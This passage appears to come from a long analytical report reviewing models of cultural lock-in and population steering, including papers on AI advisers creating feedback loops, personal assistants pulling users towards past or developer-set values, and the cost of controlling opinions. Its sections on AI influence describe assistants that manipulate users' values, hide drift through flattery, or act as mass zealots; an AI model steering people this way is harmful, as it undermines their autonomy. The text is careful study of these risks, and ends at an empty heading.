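When the changes arrived continuously, the outcome depended on their rate. One culture dominated if the population had time to settle between changes, but variety returned if they came faster. The researchers estimated that in a population of *N* people, a disturbance takes about *N* ln *N* steps to die away, where a step is one chance for two neighbours to interact. Variety should therefore return when changes come more often than once in that time. For 10,000 people, this threshold is roughly one change, anywhere in the population, every nine rounds of *N* steps. For ten million, it is one every 16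 rounds. The Wright–Fisher model shifts from near-uniformity to variety at a broadly similar rate, about one innovation every two rounds.

By this standard, any large society should remain diverse in habits that people simply copy from one another, since ten million people surely produce more than one new habit in 16 rounds. Neither outcome is a fixed state, because a uniform population jumps at long intervals from one shared variant to another, and the variants in a diverse population keep changing.

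Klemm and colleagues found that the rule that had frozen Axelrod's villages, copying only similar people, hardly mattered once there was noise. The kind of noise mattered more. Diversity could survive if each disturbance replaced all of a site's traits at once and there were enough traits per feature. Social pressure can also protect differences. In *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (2011), people respond to several neighbours together instead of one at a time, which makes diversity much more robust. The paper concludes that cultural groups may keep the world diverse by discouraging their own members from experimenting. A caste order similarly enforces conformity within each group while the society as a whole stays varied.

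### When a louder message backfires

Axelrod's model can also be used to study a simple controller that broadcasts the same message to everyone. Shibanai, Yasuno and Ishiguro (2001), in *Effects of global information feedback on diversity*, tried two versions. In one, the most common traits, one for each feature, together acted as an extra neighbour to everyone. In the other, real neighbours had influence only when their traits matched the most common ones. They concluded that mass media would tend to create differences in the long run.

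González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci (2005), in *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence*, replaced the most common traits with a fixed message. At each step, the chosen person attends to the message with probability *B* and to a neighbour otherwise. As before, the chance of being influenced depends on how much the two have in common. With ten features, 35 traits and a 50-by-50 grid, a population without a message always settled on a single culture, but which one was unpredictable. A weak message, with *B* at 0.005, brought everybody to the culture it promoted. Once *B* passed about 0.05, the population split into several cultures, and as *B* rose further, the regions that matched the message shrank.

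This happens because the message can only directly influence people who share a trait with it, and at the start about three quarters share none. A weak message works slowly, so people who have picked up parts of it have time to pass them on to their neighbours, whom the message can then influence too. A strong message completely converts the first people it influences before they can pass anything on. Their neighbours then share no trait with the message or the converts, so neither can influence them from then on.

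The conclusion that media create differences was too general. Shibanai and his co-authors had tested only one value for the number of traits and a few message strengths. In *Information Feedback and Mass Media Effects in Cultural Dynamics* (2007), González-Avella, Cosenza and colleagues covered the whole range, again with messages that repeated the most common traits. Strong messages raised diversity, but weak ones reduced it, even in populations that would have stayed diverse without any message. Weak messages were better at producing uniformity when they repeated the traits most common in each person's neighbourhood rather than in the whole population.

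A controller that pushes its message harder can therefore end up with less control. But this depends on the assumptions that the message cannot influence people who share no traits with it and that nobody ever changes a trait by chance. Random changes like those in Klemm's model would eventually give the isolated groups something in common with the rest. A controller that could start each message with something the listener already agreed with could reach these groups without waiting for such changes.

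### People who never change their minds

The *voter model* is another simple model, without features or similarity. People hold one of two opinions, and at each step one person adopts the opinion of another. In a finite connected population, everyone eventually agrees, as in the copying model without innovation. Physicists then added *zealots*, who never copy anyone, though others can copy them. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007) describes how zealots on both sides prevent consensus.

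Very few zealots, people who always hold the same opinion, are enough to determine whether a population settles. *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model* (2026) gives exact results for a population in which anybody can copy anybody. If only one side has zealots, even a single one, everyone ends up on that side. With one zealot on each side, the population never settles, and in the long run every possible split of the other voters is equally likely. Pólya's urn, started with one ball of each colour, gives the same flat distribution, but the share of each colour settles to a fixed value, while the split among voters keeps moving across the whole range. As the paper's title suggests, zealots act like mutation in the Moran model, because a zealot has the same effect on everyone else as a steady trickle of people who adopt the opinion spontaneously.

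The voters' average split matches the split among the zealots, and the swings around it get smaller as the number of zealots grows. If ten committed dissidents oppose 100 loyalists, the dissidents' side averages 9 per cent support, usually within about 3 points. To hold dissent to 1 per cent against the same ten dissidents, a controller needs 990 loyalists, and to hold it to 0.1 per cent, it needs 9,990. These numbers do not depend on how many ordinary voters there are. In this model, the number of loyalists needed rises with the number of dissidents, and it rises fastest as the controller removes the last few per cent of dissent.

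Loyalists also take a long time to shift a large population. Among a million ordinary voters, 100 loyalists and ten dissidents would need about 9,000 rounds to pull the population most of the way to its long-run balance, because people rarely copy a zealot. A controller who wanted faster change would need more loyalists, or loyalists whom people copy more often. A chatbot that many people consulted could be copied far more often than any human loyalist, but it would work poorly as a zealot if it tended to agree with what its users already thought.

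### Applying the models to people

The upkeep calculation needs a value for μ, which nobody can confidently estimate for a real society. Madsen explains that the standard estimate from a sample of artefacts is biased upwards, varies widely and improves only slowly as the sample grows. If μ is off by a factor of ten, so is the upkeep. The length of a round is just as uncertain, because people may reconsider how they greet each other every day but what to name a child only a few times in their lives.

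A good fit to data would not show how people copy, either. Neutral copying, in which people have no preference for common or new practices, reproduces the popularity of many modern practices fairly well, but *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) warns that other processes may produce very similar patterns. In one case that Madsen describes, some people prefer what is common and others prefer what is new, and the two tendencies cancel out in the totals. If a controller mistook this population for neutral copiers and silenced the novelty-seekers, the conformists would dominate, and the culture would become far more stable than the neutral model predicts.

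The people in these models have no reasons for what they do. They cannot notice that a practice harms them, resent being steered, or comply in public while privately believing something else. The models also hold the innovation rate constant, although real people may experiment more when they are bored with uniformity and less when they are afraid. The models can show that a proposed mechanism for lock-in fails even under favourable assumptions, or what it would need to work, but they cannot predict how long a particular society would stay in one cultural state.

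### Where AI enters

In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sort AI's possible effects by the part of cultural evolution they act on: *variation* (the supply of different practices), *transmission* (how people pass them on) or *selection* (which of them spread). In the copying model, variation corresponds to the innovation rate, and transmission to who copies whom and how accurately. Selection would make people favour some variants over others.

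AI can add cultural variation. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that it estimated a human would play one time in 10,000. Professionals' moves had barely improved since 1950, but they improved suddenly after the match. Players adopted some of AlphaGo's moves and also began to invent moves that neither AlphaGo nor earlier players had used. This suggests that learning from a machine doesn't have to narrow what people do, though Go has an objective measure of success that most customs lack.

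A language model can teach a language that has almost no speakers left, so the loss of the last speaker might be reversible. But models are less reliable for languages and communities with little training data, so relying on them to edit those communities' texts could erode the differences they were meant to preserve.

On selection, Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that "who to follow" suggestions on Twitter (now X) disproportionately benefited users who were already the most popular. In Deffner's terms, this concentrates influence and lowers the effective population size. Brinkmann and colleagues also describe two opposite futures. A few dominant AI models might train on one another's output until that output loses variety, or personalised models might confirm each user's views until people no longer share a picture of the world.

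The framework consists largely of conjectures, as its authors acknowledge, and does not estimate the size of any effect. The sizes matter because the effects can cancel out. If AI cut the effective number of role models from 10,000 to 1,000 but raised the innovation rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100, two people would still match about 5 per cent of the time. To measure either change, researchers would have to separate the influence of algorithms from that of institutions, older technologies and people's own choices, which Brinkmann and his co-authors list among the field's unsolved problems.

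## What do models of people and AI learning from each other predict?

In the copying models, an AI that everyone consulted would act as a single role model for the whole population but would not learn from its users. Models published in 2025 and 2026 include learning in both directions. In one, a population can stop responding to evidence, while in another it still responds, but more slowly.

### Counting the same evidence twice

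Qiu and colleagues model a group of *N* members, one AI adviser and *N* − 1 users, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. At each step, every member takes their own noisy measurement. A member's private estimate is the average of their measurements so far. Its *precision*, which reflects how much evidence supports it, rises in proportion to the number of measurements.

The adviser also combines its own estimate with those of all the users, and each user combines theirs with the adviser's, but users do not share estimates with one another. The adviser and users weight each estimate they receive by its claimed precision times a trust level, which is λ₁ for the adviser's trust in each user and λ₂ for each user's trust in the adviser. A trust level of 1 means using the full claimed precision, and 0.1 means using a tenth of it.

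Both sides mistakenly treat what they hear as independent evidence. The adviser's estimate already includes the user's measurements, so when the user treats that estimate as new evidence, the same measurements count twice. The user then reports a more confident belief, and the adviser updates its estimate again. Qiu and colleagues think this mistake occurs in real systems, because developers train models on human preferences as if earlier models had not influenced those preferences, and users regard chatbots as neutral third parties.

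Whether the recycled confidence fades or grows depends on the *trust matrix*, a table of how far each member trusts every other. The adviser's row contains λ₁ for each user, each user's row contains λ₂ for the adviser, and every other entry is zero. Leaving new measurements aside, suppose that the adviser's precision *a* and each user's precision *u* both grow by the same factor η at every step:

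η*a* = (*N* − 1)λ₁*u*  and  η*u* = λ₂*a*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

η² = (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, recycled confidence fades and new measurements keep their influence. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a constant rate, so new measurements soon have almost no influence.

Qiu and colleagues illustrate how little trust lock-in requires with an example of 100 users and both trust levels at 0.1, which gives a product of 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. But trust has to be at least slightly above 0.1 for lock-in to occur. At exactly 0.1, the population still converges on the truth, though its claimed precision grows with the square of time, so people become overconfident even as their estimate keeps improving.

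As printed, the theorem is that the private estimate has no chance of converging on the truth above the threshold. That can't be right, because the private estimate is an average of independent measurements, which must approach the truth whatever anyone else believes. The proof is about the combined estimate, which includes what members have heard from each other, so the authors evidently meant that one.

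### How wrong the belief is, and how long it lasts

In this theorem, a belief is "false" if it misses the truth by any amount. With 100 users and both trust levels at 0.11, recycled confidence grows by 10 per cent per step. By step 50, a user's own measurements make up less than 1 per cent of the weight in their combined estimate, and by step 100 about one part in 8,000. But the equations imply that the final estimate is about as accurate as an average of 1,300 measurements, so its typical error is 3 per cent of the error in a single measurement. If both trust levels are 0.2, the estimate freezes sooner and the typical error is about 8 per cent of that in a single measurement.

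These errors are small because the model's early measurements are as good as its later ones and share no bias. Real evidence, however, often improves over time. A population that stopped learning astronomy before the telescope would have kept believing that the Earth is at the centre of the universe, one of the paper's examples of a false belief. The model supports the worry about locking in such beliefs only if one also assumes that early evidence is misleading.

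The freeze also lasts only while trust stays high. Suppose both trust levels fall from 0.11 to 0.09 at step 100. The product drops to 0.81, and the recycled confidence shrinks by 10 per cent per step. After about 65 more steps, the members' own measurements carry as much weight as the confidence left over from before, and the estimate moves towards the truth again. A lone user cannot unlock the belief, but the developer could do so alone by reducing λ₁, which represents how strongly the adviser learns from its users. Cutting λ₁ to 0.08 while users' trust stays at 0.11 brings the product down to 0.88.

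Members end up agreeing with each other whether the population is below or above the threshold, but they agree on the truth only below it. A fall in diversity would therefore not show which side of the threshold a real population was on.

Whether a chatbot with millions of users passes the threshold depends on how fast trust falls as the number of users grows, because the model multiplies trust by that number. Qiu and colleagues note in a footnote that trust tends to fall as groups grow, so a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the adviser divides a fixed total of trust among its users, the product no longer depends on their number. With a total of 1, the product equals λ₂, and lock-in requires users to trust the adviser more than they trust themselves. The worked example, by contrast, gives the adviser a total trust of 10 in its users.

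By the same arithmetic, the loop between a personal assistant and its single user exceeds the threshold only if λ₁λ₂ is above 1, which requires at least one of them to trust the other more than itself. If that happened to many people separately, each could become stuck on a different belief, and the population would be locked in but diverse.

The authors acknowledge that fact-checking and AI knowledge that doesn't come from human opinion would also counteract the loop, though their equations include neither. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) uses a different model, which leaves out precision. In it, people repeatedly average the beliefs of those around them, while an AI summarises everyone's current beliefs and feeds the summary back. The population reaches a consensus even without the AI, but the AI can change how far that consensus lies from the best estimate that people's combined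 information would allow.

### Opinions in a simulation

To test the idea on opinions in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. The simulated people, or agents, took their opening opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them. There were four topics:

- whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's first election;
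- whether population decline is good for future generations;
- whether *Citizens United*, a court ruling on campaign spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics;
- whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis.

In each round, every agent consulted an "authority", which was another copy of the same model. The authority read opinions from the group and replied with a view. The agent's prompt described the authority as an expert and specified how much to trust it. The agent then restated its opinion in fewer than ten words, and a larger model placed that opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extremes.

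On all four topics, the opinions clustered near 0.1 or 0.9. The agents in the Ginsburg run started in two camps, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. The same pattern appeared in eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

The prompts probably contributed to the extreme results. Agents had to take an unambiguous stance and were not allowed to call the issue complex, which discouraged positions near the middle. The authority was told to pick one of the existing opinions, although it sometimes wrote its own. This resembles copying with very little innovation, which is bound to reduce variety. The agents were also easily swayed. After a single consultation, one agent whose prompt specified only "slightly elevated" trust went from believing that pride had cost Ginsburg her legacy to believing that her resilience justified staying on.

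The agents and the authority were copies of one model, so they may also have shared a leaning that would have moved them to the same end of the scale without any feedback loop. A comparison run in which the authority never saw the agents' opinions would have helped test this.

More seriously, the agents receive no new evidence during a run. The simulation can therefore show that agents converge, but not that they resist evidence, which is what separates lock-in from ordinary agreement. The authors suggest adding new evidence in later simulations. They also look for falling diversity in real ChatGPT conversations, but that analysis belongs with the other observations of deployed systems.

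### Assistants anchored to the past

Qiu's adviser is the same for everyone. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give each person a personal assistant that learns the user's values and, by acting on what it has learned, pulls the user back towards them. A person's values *V* are a point in a space with 60 dimensions, 40 of them shared by the whole society and 20 specific to a community. *M* is the assistant's picture of those values, and *E* is the set of values that would serve the person best in current conditions. At each step the two update as follows:

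change in *V* = *w*(*E* − *V*) + *s*(*V*′ − *V*) + α(*M* − *V*) + noise

change in *M* = λ(*V* − *M*)

The first term represents learning from experience, at rate *w*. In the second, *V*′ is the average across the person's social contacts, and *s* is the strength of their influence. The third represents the assistant's influence, with strength α. In this model, λ is the assistant's learning rate and is unrelated to Qiu's trust levels.

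Suppose conditions change at a steady speed *v*. Eventually the user and the assistant move at that speed too. For the assistant to do so, λ(*V* − *M*) must equal *v*, so it trails the user by *v*/λ. The user feels a backward pull of α*v*/λ and must overcome it by learning from experience. If everyone faces the same conditions, the social pull cancels out on average, which leaves *w*(*E* − *V*) = *v* + α*v*/λ, or

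*E* − *V* = (α + λ)/(λ*w*) × *v*

The fraction is the number of steps the user lags behind. At the paper's default rates, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, a person without AI influence is 20 steps behind. With α = 0.1 the lag is 40 steps, and with α = 0.5 it is 120.

The table also shows how long the equations predict people will take to close half the gap after conditions change suddenly. The last column comes from an extension in which institutions respond to what people value, so when people change more slowly, conditions do too. Tomašev and colleagues call this *double stagnation*. The column gives the speed of change relative to a world where institutions ignore public opinion, assuming that institutions adjust at the same rate as people learn.

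| AI influence (α) | Lag behind steady change | Time to close half of a sudden gap | Speed of change with responsive institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 14 steps | 50% |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 25 steps | 33% |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 80 steps | 14% |

In the basic model, what Tomašev and colleagues call "value lock-in" is mostly delay. None of the cases in the table stops changing. People under strong AI influence eventually change as fast as everyone else, only later, and Tomašev and colleagues prove that the effect of any single shock dies away. They still describe a strongly influenced population as "trapped" after a large shock, but the run behind that description ended 120 steps after the shock. At the default rates, about 37 per cent of the gap would remain at that point, and it would still be closing.

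A delay can still be harmful, and users may not notice it. The assistant trails its user by *v*/λ however strong its influence is, so the two remain close while both fall behind the world. With a steady drift of 0.002 per step, on a scale from −1 to 1, the gap between them is only 0.02. The paper's formula then gives a 99.8 per cent probability that a person will use the assistant. Flattery makes the gap even harder to see. However, the equations for *V* do not include this probability, so the assistant still influences a simulated person who gives it up as strongly as before. A model that let people leave would produce shorter delays whenever they noticed the problem.

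Change stops only in an extension of the model where the assistant also filters what people learn about the world. If the assistant supplies a share φ of their feedback, the strength of learning from experience falls to *w*(1 − φ) and the assistant's pull rises to α + φ*w*. With α at 0.1, the lag rises from 40 steps to 90 when φ is 0.5, and to 490 when φ is 0.9. It grows without limit only as φ approaches 1, the point at which people learn about the world only through the assistant.

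The utility measure in this model treats *E* as the right direction of change, so any pull towards the past counts as harm, and the best level of AI influence is as close to zero as possible. This conclusion would be wrong for a society sliding towards cruelty, where assistants that held people to their earlier values might protect them. The authors acknowledge this, giving the erosion of human rights protections as an example. The model also keeps the population fixed. In reality, young people with no past values to preserve would gradually replace those whom the assistants had held back.

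### Where uniformity comes from

The personal assistants do not make people alike. If conditions stop changing, each assistant catches up with its user, so *M* equals *V* and the α term vanishes. Only two opposing effects then remain. Experience draws each community towards its own best values, and social influence draws communities together.

If two groups' best values lie at +1 and −1, the groups settle at +⅓ and −⅓ when learning from experience and social influence are equally strong, as in the default settings, and at about ±0.05 when social influence is ten times as strong. As social influence grows further, they approach what Tomašev and colleagues call *normative mode collapse*, in which everyone holds the average of what would suit each community, even though that average may suit none of them. The collapse would be the same without any AI. It depends on people listening to others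 however much they disagree. If people ignore those whose values are too different, as in Axelrod's villages, separate clusters can survive.

AI becomes a cause of uniformity in an appendix, which adds values set by the developer. Companies already train models to follow central documents, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In the appendix, the assistant's picture of its user shifts towards a fixed point *C* at rate *c*, while it continues to learn from the user at rate λ. In the long run, this pulls every user towards *C* with strength

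*g* = α*c*/(λ + *c*)

This pull persists once conditions are stable, unlike the pull towards a person's own past. Suppose *C* is 0, the two groups never meet, and the assistant gives equal weight to user and developer. The groups then settle at ±0.5 instead of ±1 when α is 0.1, and at about ±0.17 when α is 0.5.

A developer could therefore make people much more alike without any contact between them, but complete uniformity is hard to achieve. To shrink the groups' differences to 5 per cent of their natural size, *g* has to be 19 times the rate at which people learn from their own circumstances. Filtering makes this far easier. The paper treats the two extensions separately, but combining them gives ±0.06 when α is only 0.1 and the assistant also supplies nine tenths of people's feedback.

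In control terms, *C* is a target that the developer chooses, and the resulting state is an attractor. The state requires upkeep, because each group would drift back to its own best values if the developer removed *C*, but the upkeep would involve little more than continuing to run the product. The population's members are held in place, but the developer could still steer them as easily as before, because moving *C* would move everyone with it.

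The appendices describe another way people can become similar. When assistants learn from one another's output faster than from their users, their representations of different users converge, even if those users have no connection to one another. Each user is then pulled towards values that are partly someone else's.

### Loosening the anchor

The remedy that Tomašev and colleagues propose is *adaptive alignment*, in which the assistant's influence weakens when its user has fallen behind. If *d* is the distance between the user's values and the best ones for current conditions, the influence changes at the rate

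−ηα*d*² + κ(α₀ − α)

The first part reduces α when *d* is large, and the second returns it to its normal level α₀. When η*d*² equals κ, α settles at half of α₀. In a simulated shock, users whose assistants adjusted α this way adapted, while users whose assistants kept α at 0.8 stayed close to their old values for much longer.

Weakening the assistant's influence is not enough if its picture of the user stays out of date, because that picture starts to pull the user back once they have adapted and α recovers. The authors therefore also make the assistant learn faster when *d* is large. Even with α held constant at 0.5, raising the learning rate λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 120 steps to 40. The authors warn that rapid updating could make assistant and user oscillate.

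Both adjustments require the assistant to know *d*, and therefore *E*. Nobody can observe which values would serve a person best, and the paper acknowledges that a real system would need a substitute measure. Whoever chose that measure would decide when people had "fallen behind" and which way they should move. That is close to the power to set *C*, so a remedy for personal lock-in could become a way to steer people centrally. Having the assistant learn faster from the user avoids this problem because it doesn't require a judgment about which values the user should hold.

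### When everyone takes the shortcut

Two other models from 2026 address whether people would settle into a way of *using* AI that harms them collectively. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) compare people who let AI produce most of their work ("substitute") with people who take its advice but do the work themselves ("complement"). They start from Joseph Henrich's model of how skills accumulate. Learners copy the most skilled person they can find and usually fall short, but a few do better than the person they copied and raise the standard for the next generation. Progress therefore depends on how much learners' results vary as well as on their average.

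The researchers assume that AI reduces both the typical copying error and the spread of results. With an error of 1, a spread of 0.5 and 1,000 people, Henrich's approximation gives an average gain of 2.74 units of skill per generation. Substitution that halves the error and the spread halves the gain to 1.37. Complementary use that cuts the error by 20 per cent and the spread by 5 per cent leaves the gain almost unchanged, at 2.76. Substitution is still better for the individual, who ends up on average 0.36 units below the best person, compared with 0.53 with complementary use and 0.71 without AI. Because people imitate those who are currently doing well, substitution takes over any population in which everyone mixes.

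Strong boundaries between groups can reverse this result. If substitution has not already spread through every group, groups of complement users eventually do better than the rest, and others then copy them. In one simulation, complementary use won when 85 per cent of contacts were within groups, but across a wider set of runs it needed more than 90 per cent.

The habit of substitution is stable in this model, but the culture isn't frozen, because skills keep rising at half the speed. The outcome also depends on AI always narrowing the spread by a fixed amount. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that neither Henrich's model nor their extension has strong quantitative support, and that developers might respond to convergence by making AI output more varied. An AI that suggested unfamiliar strategies, as AlphaGo did for Go players, could widen the spread.

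Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, uses a prisoner's dilemma as the core of an argument about whether people check what AI gives them. Suppose two colleagues each get 3 if both check their AI's work and 2 if neither does. If only one checks, the careless one gets 4 for being faster, and the careful one gets 1. Each does better by skipping the checks, whatever the other does, so both skip them and get 2 instead of 3.

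To extend this to a whole population, Hila adapts Arthur's model of competing technologies. The value of delegating to AI when *n* people do so is

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, and *r* is the benefit of working as others do. (This *C* is unrelated to the developer's values.) Beyond some level of use, quality falls as unchecked errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. Delegation can still remain attractive, because it takes little effort and careful workers cannot keep up with everyone else. Hila calls this state *delegation lock-in*.

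No simulation or data supports the argument, and it allows for other outcomes. Colleagues who talk to each other can agree to check their work, and institutions can require them to disclose AI use and document their sources. A lasting minority who prefer to verify can also prevent complete delegation. Hila describes all these states as metastable, meaning they hold until conditions change enough to move the population into another. Even delegation lock-in may collapse if errors become too common.

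In Qiu's model, a minority like this could protect everyone else. With 100 users and trust levels of 0.11, the product is 1.21. If 18 users stopped relying on the adviser, it would fall to 0.99, and the shared belief would respond to evidence again, even among the 82 who still relied on the adviser. But at trust levels of 0.2, 75 users would have to stop.

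## Does diversity make a population harder to control?

In Qiu's model, a minority protects everyone else. The broader claim is that differences of any kind protect a population. No single message will move the devout, the sceptical, the anxious and the bored, so anyone who wants to steer them all has to find out who is who and prepare something different for each. If that is right, a population with more kinds of people is harder to control, and convergence makes a population easier to steer even when nobody intended it.

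### Nine kinds of people and three messages

The main theoretical support for the claim is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby introduced as a game. An opponent picks a row of a table, a regulator who can see that choice picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. In the table below, the rows are nine kinds of resident, the columns are three messages a campaign can send, and the letters are residents' possible responses.

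| Kind of resident | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |
| 4 | d | e | f |
| 5 | e | f | d |
| 6 | f | d | e |
| 7 | g | h | i |
| 8 | h | i | g |
| 9 | i | g | h |

In the basic version of the game, no letter appears twice in a column, so no message has the same effect on two kinds of resident. Suppose the campaign wants everyone to do *a*. It can get the first three kinds to do so by sending message 1 to the first, message 3 to the second and message 2 to the third, but *a* appears nowhere else in the table. At best, it can bring three of the other six kinds to *d* and three to *g*.

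In general, each message can produce a given outcome for only one kind of resident, so *c* messages can produce it for at most *c* kinds. With *r* kinds there must be at least *r*/*c* outcomes, which here is 9/3 = 3. In bits, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses, or about 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6. Three is only a lower limit, and in the nine-by-three table that Ashby printed, the best possible play still leaves five outcomes.

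The regulator must also know which row it faces, so its power depends on how much information it can receive and send. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces an enemy with ten divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at 2 bits a letter, can report 576,000 bits, less than 6 per cent of the enemy's daily variety. The general can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a 12-hour day.

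Ashby applied the same reasoning to dictators and concluded that Hitler's control over Germany "amounted to just 1 man-power", though he accepted that only the future could test this. The figure leaves out the officials, police and informers who acted for Hitler and were therefore part of the regulator. The amount of information a dictator needs also depends on how much he wants to control. Keeping people from organising against the regime requires far less information than deciding what each of them has for dinner.

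### More messages or fewer kinds of people

A campaign with too few messages can add more or reduce the number of kinds of people it has to deal with. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who applied Ashby's law to companies and governments, discussed both options in radio lectures in 1973. He argued that ministers and civil servants, vastly outnumbered by the public, had to increase their own variety or "attenuate" the public's. Statistical averages attenuate variety by discarding detail. Schools that reward only the right answer reduce the variety of the pupils themselves, and editors reduce the variety of what people can read. Beer put most of his hope in computers, which he thought could help governments match the variety of the societies they ran. He had been working on such a system in Chile until the military coup ended the project.

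*The Trouble with the View from Above* (James C. Scott, Cato Unbound, 2010) describes a case of extreme attenuation, in which removing variety made forests easier to manage at first but more expensive to maintain later. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony began to replace mixed woodland with straight rows of spruce or pine, all of the same age. Work crews then needed only a few simple rules, and for nearly a century the new forests gave steady yields at low cost. But once the soil built up by the old woodland was exhausted, growth declined, and the trees were more vulnerable to disease and storms. Owners spent heavily on fertilisers and pesticides, and tried to bring back the birds and insects that the planting had driven out.

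Scott's main subject is *legibility*, meaning how easily officials can identify and count what they govern. A state can make people more legible without making them more alike. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent surname, and neighbours identified each other by names like "the miller" or "son of Giovanni". Officials who didn't know these people needed fixed names to tax or conscript them individually. Surnames increased the state's variety, because officials could now treat each household differently.

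Before surnames, the state struggled because its subjects were hard to identify, which is a different problem from their being diverse. Scott illustrates this with the film *Witness*, in which a detective cannot find an Amish boy because the Amish have no telephones and many of them share a few last names. Uniformity protected the boy. People can also make themselves hard to identify on purpose. When Florence tried to register its inhabitants in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a tenth in the countryside, and Scott attributes the project's failure largely to foot-dragging.

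Measuring people can change them too. After France began taxing houses by the number of their doors and windows, peasants built homes with as few openings as possible, which made the houses more alike, though nobody had intended that. The state recovered the lost revenue by raising the rate, but the damage to rural health lasted more than a century.

In the same debate, Levy's *Letters Department* (2010) points out that Scott's planners respond to their ignorance by reshaping society until they can know what they need to administer it, and that they often succeed. Standardisation can also create variety. The economist Donald Boudreaux argued in the Cato Unbound exchange that common measures and records encourage innovation by letting strangers trade and combine ideas over long distances.

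### When one response is enough

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called Ashby's law "a limited tautology" and argued that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore many phenomena that contradict it, and may overlook effective ways of controlling a system. Ashby had already conceded part of this, writing that the law "owes nothing to experiment" because it concerns the possible arrangements of a table. The law is a theorem, so it cannot be false, but it may not describe a given society.

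The doubtful assumption is that no response has the same effect on two kinds of people. Sweden's new road signs, for example, worked on both devout and sceptical drivers. Ashby himself relaxed the assumption by letting an outcome appear up to *k* times in each column, which lowers the minimum number of outcomes from *r*/*c* to *r*/(*kc*). If each message in the example could bring three kinds of resident to the same result (*k* = 3), three messages might be enough to bring all nine kinds to *a*. With *k* = 9, one message might be enough.

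Some controllers cope with many disturbances because they don't need to know what is wrong. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet can normally find food and escape many different poisons and other dangers. Similarly, police can stop a heretic, a joker and a smuggler by arresting them, whatever their motives, though officers still have to find all three.

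The diversity that makes a population harder to control is the number of kinds of people who would respond differently to the same intervention. A leaflet needs 200 translations to reach everyone in a city with 200 languages, but a power cut affects them all regardless of language. Measures of behavioural diversity such as entropy cannot show how much protection a population has, because they record what people do now, not how they would respond to an intervention.

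### Putting a price on steering

Mathematicians who study opinion control describe the controller's expenses with a cost function. Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent (2026), in *Speaking of Opinions*, review several models that use versions of the following one:

*J* = ∫ [½ Σ (*x*ᵢ − *g*)² + ½ν Σ *u*ᵢ²] d*t*

Here *x*ᵢ is the opinion of person *i*, on a scale from −1 to 1, *g* is the opinion the controller wants everyone to hold, and *u*ᵢ is how hard it pushes that person. The first sum penalizes every moment that people spend away from the target. The second penalizes the pushing, and ν sets how heavily. The controller chooses the pushes that minimize the total.

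This function makes diversity expensive through the squares. Suppose that people ignore one another and the controller moves each of them at a steady speed over a period *T*. Moving one person a distance *d* then takes ν*d*²/2*T* of effort, so the bill for the whole population is proportional to the average squared distance from the target. That average has two parts:

average of (*x* − *g*)² = (average of *x* − *g*)² + variance of *x*

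If everyone starts at 0 and the target is 0.5, the average squared distance from the target is 0.25. If half start at −0.5 and half at 0.5, the average opinion is still 0, but the average squared distance doubles to 0.5, because half the people now have to move twice as far.

That result depends on effort growing with the square of distance. If effort were proportional to distance, the two populations would take the same effort to control, since the average distance is 0.5 in both. The result also depends on people ignoring one another. If everyone listens equally to everyone else, opinions converge on their own, and a patient controller only has to move the average.

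The variety claim depends on it being difficult to tailor influence to each person, but the cost function adds no penalty for pushing people differently, and the controller knows everyone's opinion from the start. Estrada and colleagues acknowledge that a real controller may lack the resources to deal with people individually, and suggest giving the same push to everyone within a range of opinions. A model of lying comes closer to including a penalty for tailoring. One member of the population tells each of the others whatever will move them towards the liar's own opinion, with a penalty that grows as the lies get further from that opinion. The modellers also tried other penalties and suggested adding one for inconsistency between the lies.

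In another of the reviewed models, the controller cannot push opinions directly and can only change who hears whom, much as a social network does when it chooses which posts to show. Diversity helps this controller, because it can only draw people towards a target that lies between the lowest and highest opinions already in the population. Consensus is also impossible if a gap between neighbouring opinions is too wide for influence to cross.

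Suppose people listen only to those within 0.2 of their own opinion, and the controller wants everybody at 0.7. If everyone starts at 0.3, the controller cannot succeed, because nobody holds a higher opinion that could pull the others up. If opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, it can succeed if it rearranges the connections quickly enough. If half the people start at 0.1 and half at 0.9, it fails because neither half listens to the other.

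*Control of kinetic opinion dynamics in popularity-adaptive social networks* (Albi, Calzola and Piu, 2025) models a controller that can influence how many followers people gain. The optimal boost for an account is the benefit of boosting it divided by the penalty for doing so, multiplied by two factors. The first factor is high when the account has few followers, and the second is high when many people hold similar opinions. Scattered opinions therefore weaken the boost, but only because the modellers included that condition in the controller's objective.

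### Committed minorities and broadcasts

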